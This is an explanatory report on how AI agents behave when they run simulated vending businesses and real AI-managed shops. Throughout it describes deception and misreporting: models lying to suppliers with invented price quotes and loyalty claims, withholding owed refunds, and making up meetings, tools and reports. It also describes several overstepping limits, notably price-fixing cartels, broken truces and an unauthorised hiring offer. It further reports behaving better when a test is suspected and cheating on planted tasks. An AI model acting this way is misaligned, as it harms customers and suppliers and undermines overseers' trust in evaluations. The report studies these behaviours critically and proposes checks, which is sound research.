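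The evidence that note-keeping by itself helps is only correlational. In YC-Bench, the three highest earners wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and most of the others wrote fewer than one. YC-Bench calls note-keeping the strongest predictor of success. But Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns and still lost money, and a more capable model may take more notes and also run the business better for other reasons. A proper test would have the same model run the same business with and without the notebook.

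How the notes reach the model may matter too. *MarkovSim* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out computer simulations, points out that stored information helps only if the agent retrieves it at the right time. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests having a second model keep the notes and choose when to show reminders to the first. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the first model scored higher when it was shown all the notes at every step, and another 2.8 points higher when it was shown selected reminders instead. These tasks are far shorter than a year of trading, so the benefit to a business could be larger or smaller.

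Shi and colleagues suggest making the agent verify the state of the business before acting and turning each correction into a lasting change of policy, but they leave both of these further remedies for AutoVend's failures to future work. Ordinary software could do part of the verification by comparing every planned transfer with the stock of that product. This check would have caught Kimi K3's 49 impossible transfers before the agent submitted them. It couldn't have caught Opus 4.8's false theory about customers, because the theory was consistent with the stock records. To test that theory, the agent would have had to put some products back and see whether sales of the others fell.

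## Checking how the money was made: deception, refunds and price-fixing

A stock check can stop an impossible transfer, but it can't show whether a shop is profitable because its manager cheats. Vending-Bench gives an agent the same credit for a discount it won honestly as for one it got by inventing a rival's quote. Telling them apart requires reading the agent's emails and reasoning. Andon Labs did this for the main models it tested in 2026 and found many of them lying to suppliers, refusing refunds or agreeing prices with rivals.

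Models often misremember prices, so a false figure in an email isn't always a lie. In its September post, Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes made after compaction. It probably also misses some lies, since a model can invent a figure without saying so in its reasoning.

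### Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the solo test in February 2026. It was also "highly motivated to win", according to Andon's account in the business magazine Inc., and took concerning actions more often than earlier models. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. The fan site Claude World quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that saved hundreds of dollars.

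Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. But it was also buying from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with that one. The supplier cut its prices by 40 per cent. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the test, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers.

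In April, Andon compared Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none, and GPT-5.5 paid them all. Opus 4.7 also invented price quotes when it bargained, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 still made more money in the Arena. Andon's one mild concern about GPT-5.5 was that it had taken part in price cartels. In a later round in June, GPT-5.5 accepted no invitations to collude.

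Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than the Claude models before it. Andon Labs found no deception in its runs and no attempts to gain power over rivals. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion and decided that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices. It then agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. On a bottle of water bought for $1.50 and sold for $2.15, that increase would more than double the profit. When another competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war.

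When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, it seemed to do so for fear of punishment. It skipped one deal as "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused because "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". The two refusals look the same in a sales report, but an employer has more reason to trust the second, because a manager who holds back only for fear of punishment may collude once nobody is checking.

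### Fable 5's cartels

Claude Fable 5 reversed part of this improvement in June. Andon Labs ran five Arena games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, Andon also ran the two Claude models in other, internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

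That difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because two models with the same tendency to collude would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as large, so it sent over twelve times as many of them.

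Fable 5 often described its conduct as wrong before going ahead. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered offering a rival an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". NeuronFeed describes another case, in which Fable 5 refused a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. US law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but a seller who matches rivals' prices on its own usually breaks no law. The written refusal may therefore have kept Fable 5 within the law, even if customers paid just as much as they would have under a cartel.

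Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids misconduct only when it is easy to detect, regardless of the harm, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

### Opus 5 and the broken truces

In July, Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and it proposed or joined a cartel in all six. TechRepublic, citing Andon's findings, reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to Vending Times, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

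An invented example shows why an agent might agree to a truce on prices and then break it. Two agents run vending machines that sell the same water, which costs them $1.50 a bottle. Customers buy ten bottles a day in total, from whichever machine is cheaper. If both agents charge $2.50, they split the sales and each makes $5.00 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.49, it sells all ten bottles and makes $9.90, while the other makes nothing. Suppose the other retaliates and the price falls to $1.60, so that each makes 50 cents a day. Compared with keeping the truce, the agent that broke it gains $4.90 for each day before its rival reacts and loses $4.50 for each day of the price war. Breaking the truce is therefore profitable only if the rival is slow to react or soon ends the price war.

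TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and deals to split products between the machines. Splitting products is no safer legally, because the act also forbids competitors from dividing up a market.

Over the six games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. It was right about the simulation, where management never acted on complaints, but a real shop that ignored refund requests would lose customers and face disputes with card companies.

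### What changed in September

Andon Labs' September round matched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in four games, and none of them colluded. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't, because a model with a 25% chance of colluding in each game would still avoid it in all four about a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for Opus 5.5, because Andon Labs found that it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had colluded.

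However, all three models lied to suppliers. On day 200 of a solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. Every price was too low by nearly the same proportion, so this was not a memory error. In the run where it got sodas for $1.00, it invented a quote from the discounts its current supplier had just refused to give.

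Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 whether it could match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told a different supplier that it was already getting $2.45. Grok also lied to its rivals and refused most refunds. When a supplier sent a shipment twice by mistake, Grok wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide the duplicate, and an owner who read the notes would have found this easily.

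GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Until then, Andon had used GPT models as its example of high scores without misconduct, and GPT-6 Astra, an earlier GPT-6 model, never lied. Claude models also varied between releases. Opus 4.7 was deceptive, Opus 4.8 was not, and Fable 5 was again. So an owner can't assume that a new model will be as honest as the last one from the same company.

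Ordinary software could catch some of these lies before they reach a supplier. It could compare each price that an agent attributes to another wholesaler with that wholesaler's emails and invoices. This would have flagged the $2.45 and the refused discounts. A lie about loyalty is harder to catch automatically, though anyone who checked the order records would see it was false.

### Whether misconduct paid

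Individual lies saved money. Opus 4.6 got its 40 per cent discount, and a supplier matched Opus 5.5's invented quote. But the models that behaved worst did not generally earn the most over a year.

| Arena round in 2026 | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 paid all refunds and cited real prices; Opus 4.7 did neither |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices but Andon found no deception |
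| June, five games | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Fable 5 initiated every cartel |
| July, six games | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 broke 11 truces and paid almost no refunds |
| September, four games | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No collusion; all three lied to suppliers |

The July balances come from the Japanese news site TechFeed. Several English-language reports got them wrong. TechRepublic and Vending Times both give Opus 5's result in the competition as $11,182, and Vending Times says this was the highest balance. According to Andon Labs' leaderboard, that figure is Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. The error makes it look as if Opus 5 cheated and won, when it finished slightly behind a rival that paid far more in refunds and broke fewer truces.

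Refusing refunds made little difference to the July result. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance. Andon puts the value of refusing refunds at no more than $424 a run. Even if Opus 5 had earned $424 less, it would have finished second with about $6,600, twice as much as Kimi K3.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished only about $400 ahead. Luck could easily explain that gap, since its standard error is about $1,200 if Arena balances vary as much between games as Opus 5's solo results seem to vary between runs. The result shows that Opus 5 got no visible advantage from breaking truces and ignoring refunds, but not that honesty helped GPT-5.6 Sol win.

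The other rounds have a similar problem, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty. GPT-5.5 may have beaten Opus 4.7 because it was better at pricing or stocking, and it might have earned even more by lying. In May the more honest model, Opus 4.8, finished behind Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 was also sending large sums to fraudulent wholesalers. Measuring how lying affects earnings would require running the same model with and without it.

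There is better evidence that a model doesn't need to lie to do well. GPT-6 Astra, which held the solo record in September, never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied to its suppliers repeatedly and made about 40 per cent less. An owner who insists on honest bargaining may lose some discounts but can still have a manager that earns more than most dishonest ones.

### The dispute over "whatever it takes"

Some readers of these results blame the instructions, above all the order to do "whatever it takes", which also appears in Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). At least one version of the Arena prompt put more pressure on the agents. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes it as warning that all but the most profitable agents "will be shut down". (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

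On this view, the agents did what their employer asked. Companies bargain hard every day, and buyers often exaggerate their competing offers. People also bluff in games such as poker or Diplomacy without being dishonest elsewhere. A model that recognises that it is playing a game might reasonably do the same. Some users go further and say that the person who deploys a model should decide how ruthless it may be.

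A weakness of the comparison with games is that poker players have all agreed to a game in which the others will bluff, whereas the simulated suppliers and customers had made no such agreement. The published part of the prompt also contains no statement that the agent is playing a game, although some models worked out that they were in a simulation.

Other models' behaviour also counts against blaming the instructions. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and GPT-6 Astra told no lies, so a model can pursue the same goal honestly and do well. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, so it didn't treat its orders as permission for everything. It decided for itself which rules to keep, and its choice to fix prices after calling price-fixing illegal is hard to describe as obedience.

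The wording probably makes some difference, and a model that lies when told to do "whatever it takes" might not lie under a more careful prompt. But employers say "whatever it takes" to staff without meaning that they should break the law, and they expect staff to know that. If a model takes the phrase literally and joins a cartel, the company may still be held responsible.

Andon could settle much of the dispute by running the same model with and without an instruction forbidding lies and agreements with competitors. With 12 runs of each, the number of runs with a cartel would have to fall from nine to about three for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. If it fell that far, careful instructions would be a simple remedy, but if it barely changed, the owner would need checks that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

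The closest existing evidence comes from a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AI models. TechRepublic reports that when researchers added a clear instruction not to coerce, the worst escalation decreased in every model they tested. This suggests that explicit rules can help, though a rule against coercing a subordinate may be easier to follow than one that costs the agent money on every order. Faisal reports that Andon set explicit rules, including easy refunds, when it later gave agents real businesses to run.

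### What the developers say

Anthropic has included Andon's findings in its own safety reports, with a section on Andon's testing in the Opus 4.6 system card. The Mythos Preview card, as *Andon Labs* summarises it, reports that an early version of that model was "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6. The early version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed.

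Anthropic replied that Andon had not tested the finished model because Anthropic had been unable to provide it. Anthropic's internal tests showed that the final version behaved better towards others, and the company expected at least a modest improvement on Andon's test too. That prediction may be right, but only repeating the Arena games with the final model could confirm it.

Anthropic's broader tests had more favourable results than Andon's. On its release page for Opus 4.7, Anthropic rated the model a modest improvement on Opus 4.6, while Andon found that the two behaved much the same. On the same page, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Within days of that announcement, there were reports that Opus 5 had formed cartels.

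Both sets of results can be correct. Anthropic's rating for Opus 4.7 is an overall score for misaligned behaviour from an automated audit, and a model can score well overall while behaving badly when money is the only goal. A longer job also gives an agent more chances to lie. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lying in any message, a short audit would rarely catch it, but over a simulated year of 3,000 messages it would have a 95 per cent chance of lying at least once. An owner should therefore give more weight to a long test with a profit target than to a low average rate of deception across other situations.

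Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the April result on X and contrasted GPT-5.5's clean tactics with Opus 4.7's lies and unpaid refunds. The contrast was fair at the time, but five months later GPT-6 Sol was inventing quotes too, so a buyer who had chosen OpenAI's models for their honesty would have had to check again.

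## Checking whether the model knew it was being tested

An agent that lies to a supplier in Vending-Bench might also lie to a real one, or it might be lying only because it has worked out that the supplier doesn't exist. The email would read the same in both cases. Simulation awareness, a model's stated belief that it is in a test and not the real world, therefore affects what an owner can conclude from a run. Even without that belief, an agent can get a misleading score if it profits from shortcuts in the software or if the simulated customers don't behave like real ones.

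### What the agents wrote about the simulation

Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation. Before it agreed to fix prices, it reasoned that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". At other times it considered what punishment the designers might have programmed in. Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund it owed for a defective item, reasoning that "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

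Claude Fable 5.2 went further in November 2026. According to 新智元, which retells a post by Andon, the model recalled reading in the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. Backlund and Petersson described their first version that way in February 2025. Fable 5.2 also suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, took customer complaints for test questions, and doubted that its trading partners were real.

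Some of these suspicions were correct, since Andon Labs lists dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands among the test's features. But real businesses face all three, so a careful buyer might act the same way without suspecting a test. According to the instructions, the agent's performance "will be evaluated after a year", but an employer could also say this to a new manager.

### Effects on conduct

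*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which reports tests of models in simulated computer environments, distinguishes two beliefs that distort results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave because nobody can get hurt, so the test overstates how badly it would act in real use. If it thinks someone is examining its ethics, it may behave well for the examiner, and the test then understates the risk. Fable 5's thought about the refund fits the first pattern. Opus 4.8's worry about programmed punishment is closer to the second and may partly explain its cleaner record.

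The clearest evidence that models can behave differently when they believe they are being tested comes from outside business. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The sentence may have worked partly as a reminder to behave, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, which had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. An owner shouldn't assume that a model that passes an obvious honesty test will be as honest at work.

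*SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control robots, found a similar but weaker pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of those where it didn't. This comparison can't show that suspicion made the model safer, because an obviously dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and a refusal. In one episode, a model recognised the test and considered that it should perhaps refuse, but then went ahead with the pour because it guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done".

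Anthropic's own audits suggest that the problem is growing. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic's investigator used tools that read a model's internal state, so the count doesn't depend only on what the model wrote. But as cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed behaviour, so an owner can't tell which way to adjust the test results, or by how much.

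### Effects on earnings

Suspicion can also make an agent a worse trader. Fable 5.2 placed small orders and bargained weakly, which raised its costs by about 40 per cent. For the invented can of cola that costs $1.00 and sells for $2.00, an increase of that size would cut the daily profit from $6.00 to $3.60.

Andon Labs attributes only part of Fable 5.2's twelfth place to its reluctance to take risks, and 新智元 also mentions a weak memory. The model's suspicions may have held it back, but it still did much better than Fable 5.1, earning about $4,200 more than Andon had reported for that model. It also earned slightly more than Opus 5.5.

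Awareness of being tested also doesn't explain every weak result. Opus 4.8 paid fraudsters and left its machine mostly empty, which could have lowered its balance whether or not it believed it was in a simulation.

Andon could measure the effect by adapting peralice's method, running Fable 5.2 with and without a sentence saying that the shop is a test and comparing bank balances as well as lies and unpaid refunds. If the balances varied as much as Opus 5's seem to, about ten runs of each kind would be enough to distinguish a $2,000 difference from luck. But a model that already suspects a test might ignore the sentence, so finding no difference wouldn't prove that its suspicions had no effect.

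### Formulas and suppliers that an agent can exploit

Remembering the paper doesn't tell an agent the numbers for its own products, but it does tell the agent what to measure. If version 2 still uses a straight-line relationship between price and sales, two prices are enough to find the best one. Suppose the agent sells 6 cans of the invented cola a day at $2.00 and 3.75 at $2.50, after averaging out weather and weekends. It loses 4.5 sales for every extra dollar, so sales would reach zero at about $3.33. With a straight line, the most profitable price is halfway between that point and the cost of the can:

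best price = ($3.33 + $1.00) / 2 = $2.17

A real shopkeeper can't be sure the line is straight and would have to try more prices. But $2.17 is barely more profitable than $2.00, so knowing the formula adds little profit here. That fits Fable 5.2's result, since the model recalled how sales worked but still overpaid for its stock.

The suppliers offer a bigger opportunity for exploitation. In the 2025 version, their replies came from a language model, which has no real costs to cover. Unless the software sets a minimum price, a persuasive agent could talk a supplier into a price that would ruin a real wholesaler, or even into giving goods away. The 40 per cent discount that Opus 4.6 won by falsely claiming loyalty may show skilful, if dishonest, bargaining, or that the supplier was too easy to persuade.

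E-Commerce Bench limits this problem by giving honest suppliers fixed minimum prices. For Vending-Bench, a tester could have the same agent bargain with suppliers played by several different language models. If only one model gave the large discounts, the agent would have found a weakness in that model, and an owner couldn't expect the same savings from human sellers.

### Whether simulated customers react like real ones

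Shi and colleagues list the original Vending-Bench as having no basis in real commercial data. To check their own simulation, AutoVend, against real machines, they reconstructed each machine's daily stock and simulated its sales at reference prices in neutral weather. The check therefore tests how sales depend on the products in a machine, but not how they respond when the agent changes a price.

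AutoVend's untested price elasticities range from 2.4 to 3.5, depending on the type of site. For one product among many, AutoVend's sales are roughly proportional to

(price / reference price)<sup>−elasticity</sup>

Suppose a drink costs the agent ¥3, sells for ¥5 and sells ten times a day, for a daily profit of ¥20. The table shows what would happen if the agent raised the price to ¥6. The elasticity of 1 is an invented case in which real customers care much less about price than AutoVend's do.

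| Elasticity | Drinks sold per day at ¥6 | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | ¥25.0 |
| 2.4 | 6.5 | ¥19.4 |
| 3.5 | 5.3 | ¥15.8 |

So the same decision could raise profit by a quarter or cut it by a fifth. An agent that learned from AutoVend to avoid price rises might undercharge real customers, and a good pricing score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Sales records alone can't show which elasticity is right, because shops often change prices when demand is also changing. Setting prices at random avoids this problem. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, randomly assigned more than 800 real vending machines to different price levels for three to six months, then introduced the same discounted prices on all of them. Customers who had seen different past prices now faced the same ones, so any difference in their purchases could show how past prices affected them.

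Xu found that the prices people had seen before affected demand. The number of customers fell immediately after a price increase and then recovered. The AutoVend and original Vending-Bench simulations keep each product's reference price fixed, so an agent can try a higher price for a week or two and get a fair picture of its long-term effect, apart from random noise. With a real machine, the same trial could end before customers had got used to the price, and the agent might wrongly reverse a profitable increase.

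### What a tester can do

Some signs of a simulation are easy to remove. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after a simulated habitat for astronauts and, in early trials, inferred that it wasn't real. The designers replaced sensor clocks that started from zero with calendar dates, gave the crew the names of living astronauts, and made time advance slightly with each tool call. In the 672 episodes analysed later, only three of the agents' reports used the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and in none of the three did the agent claim to be in one. But the designers had used these same reports to judge whether their changes worked, and an agent may have doubts that it doesn't report.

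Imitating a model's real use more closely can also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared rates of test awareness in GPT-5.2 using three measures. On all three, the rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, far closer than in handcrafted alignment tests. Testers need records of real use for this comparison, and few businesses have let a model manage them long enough to provide any.

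Keeping the rules secret would stop future models from learning them in training. Andon Labs has published the system prompt, including the agent's name and the machine's street address, so a newer model might recognise Vending-Bench 2 from its first few lines. A tester can withhold the sales formulas and still tell the agent how it will be scored. But outsiders can't examine a secret formula for the kinds of weaknesses described above.

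Changing the city, products and suppliers would make a remembered paper less useful, although an agent could still recognise the general pattern of a vending test. The new scenarios may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester would have to pay to rerun earlier models before comparing scores.

Real data makes simulated customers more believable, but it covers only what the original shops did. A record of drinks sold at ¥5 can't show how many people would have bought them at ¥6. More broadly, Pan and colleagues say that realism makes evaluation harder, because real markets contain hidden information and have no single correct course of action.

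A tester can search the transcripts of any simulation for signs of awareness. *Trilemma* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. An agent that only notices time moving with each tool call counts as aware of a simulation, while one that thinks someone built the situation for it counts as suspecting an evaluation. Reporting the two separately in a business test, alongside each run's balance and misconduct, would show whether runs in which the agent suspected an evaluation differed from the others.

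These counts can be too high or too low. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to look for awareness, but when people checked the positive results for models other than Claude, all were false or ambiguous. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the tools sometimes missed Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, because its reasoning differed from that of earlier models. For some models, testers can see too little of the reasoning to search it. Fable 5.2 showed no sign of awareness in *SayDo*, but the testers had only summaries of its reasoning.

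Petersson's slides for his AI Engineer talk suggest two remedies: making simulations more realistic or putting models in the real world. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models run real businesses. A model can still mistake reality for a test. Astra once dismissed a 64-character code as synthetic because it counted only 63 characters. A model managing a shop could make a similar mistake about a customer and refuse a real person a refund on the grounds that nobody would be harmed.

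## Comparing simulated results with real shops run by models

Customers in a real shop don't follow a formula. Since 2025, Andon Labs has put models in charge of office vending machines, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, working with Anthropic on some of the vending machines. People helped the model in every trial, so judging the results requires knowing what those people did as well as what the model decided.

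### A month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers were Anthropic employees.

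Andon's staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The trial had real customers and goods, but it didn't test whether the agent could bargain with real suppliers.

The shop lost money, most steeply after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. The agent bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

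Customers also talked the agent into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. That discount would halve the profit on the invented $2.00 can of cola. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The model's strangest errors began on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. After a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes of an invented meeting in which the team told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. After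 that, it went back to normal work.

The agent responded to a correction by making up more things, as in the simulated run that ended with emails to the FBI. This time, one of the things it made up happened to end the episode, but an owner couldn't rely on that happening again.

### Seven machines by August 2025

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers the company's seven machines at AI and related companies. More than 500 people had used them. None of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. On most days, several customers at each site tried to trick the agent.

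During one promotion, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon counts the credit sale as a direct loss of $49,000, but the loss was mostly on paper, since all seven machines together had sold only a little over $14,000 of goods. The agent later asked Andon for advice and cancelled the promotion's orders.

Human approval prevented other losses. A customer set up a Slack profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A person had to approve every purchase, so the agent never bought them. The machines' results therefore overstate how well the agents would have done alone.

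The agents also made things up. When an Andon employee asked an agent that used GPT-5 how it ordered from Amazon, the agent described a tool that didn't exist, including its name and inputs. Another agent invented a monthly safety inspection report with findings. Andon says that agents invented things like these to please the person asking, and that this accounted for practically all the deception it found.

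Like the simulated collapses of early 2025, an episode in one office began with an ordinary delay. Andon's staff were slow to handle some refunds, and after about half an hour the agent acting as chief executive was writing notes about a "nuclear" payment "apocalypse".

### Phase two and its many changes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reported that a second phase went better than the first. Weeks with losses became rare as the phase went on, and the agent expanded the business to New York and London. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. People still delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and the agent had to check with a person before buying anything.

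Anthropic gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. It also instructed the agent to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Anthropic then added two other agents, one to act as chief executive and one to design and sell merchandise.

Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes. This is plausible, because a shopkeeper who looks up the price of a tungsten cube before selling it is less likely to sell at a loss. But the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed during the same months, so the results can't show how much each one helped. Andon also bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from engraved cubes, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic had shops in three cities, so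 it could have kept the old model in one and given it the new tools, which would have separated the effect of the model from that of the tools at least roughly.

The chief executive agent shows why a single encouraging number can mislead. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items halved, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the agent. The two agents shared the same model and many of the same blind spots, so an owner shouldn't count a second copy of a model as an independent check on the first.

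Customers could still lead the agents into mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

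### The newsroom machine

Anthropic wanted to test the setups from both phases on people it didn't control, so it let Wall Street Journal reporters use them. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) lists the agent's tasks as ordering stock, setting prices and making a profit. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters soon persuaded the agent to give away all its stock. An earlier Slashdot headline gave the loss as hundreds of dollars.

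The reporters were looking for weaknesses, so the giveaway doesn't show how often ordinary customers would try the same thing. But if a shop is open to the public, someone will eventually try it, and a trick that works can spread quickly. The giveaway also casts some doubt on the phase two profits, because Anthropic's shop earned some of them while its customers were losing interest in fooling it.

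### Andon Market

Andon opened a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000, a company card and an order to make a profit to Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, and set the prices and opening hours. It also advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

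People do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so their income doesn't depend on the shop's revenue.

Accounts differ on how much Luna manages. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". In a passage from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that Slashdot quotes, a clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store," with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored requests to check the back room because doing so would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster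 and asking him to remove it. Even so, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

The clerk's account deserves more weight than Luna's, because Luna sometimes makes up details about the shop. Moneywise reports that Luna told an NBC interviewer why a tea suited the store's brand, then emailed within minutes to admit that the store sold no tea.

The shop struggled from the start. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described empty front windows, no price tags and far too many candles. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Stan reported in August that the shop had not made a profit, as the founders had expected.

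In September, a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, visited the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The shop had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Its balance had fallen by $40,000 in about five months, or $8,000 a month. At that rate, the money would run out around the end of April 2027, about a year after the shop opened, though it could last longer because some of the spending was on setup.

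The actual loss is probably larger. Luna had hired two full-time workers, who would cost about $6,900 a month at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. That would leave only $1,100 of the monthly $8,000 for rent, stock and model fees, so Andon is probably paying some of these costs separately.

### The dismissal in August

Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. For months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

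*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) draws on Andon's own account, which gives other signs of weak control. The worker once used the company card for a snack run after Luna had withdrawn its permission. Late arrivals had left the store closed for hours. After months of hesitation, Luna hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been under-qualified.

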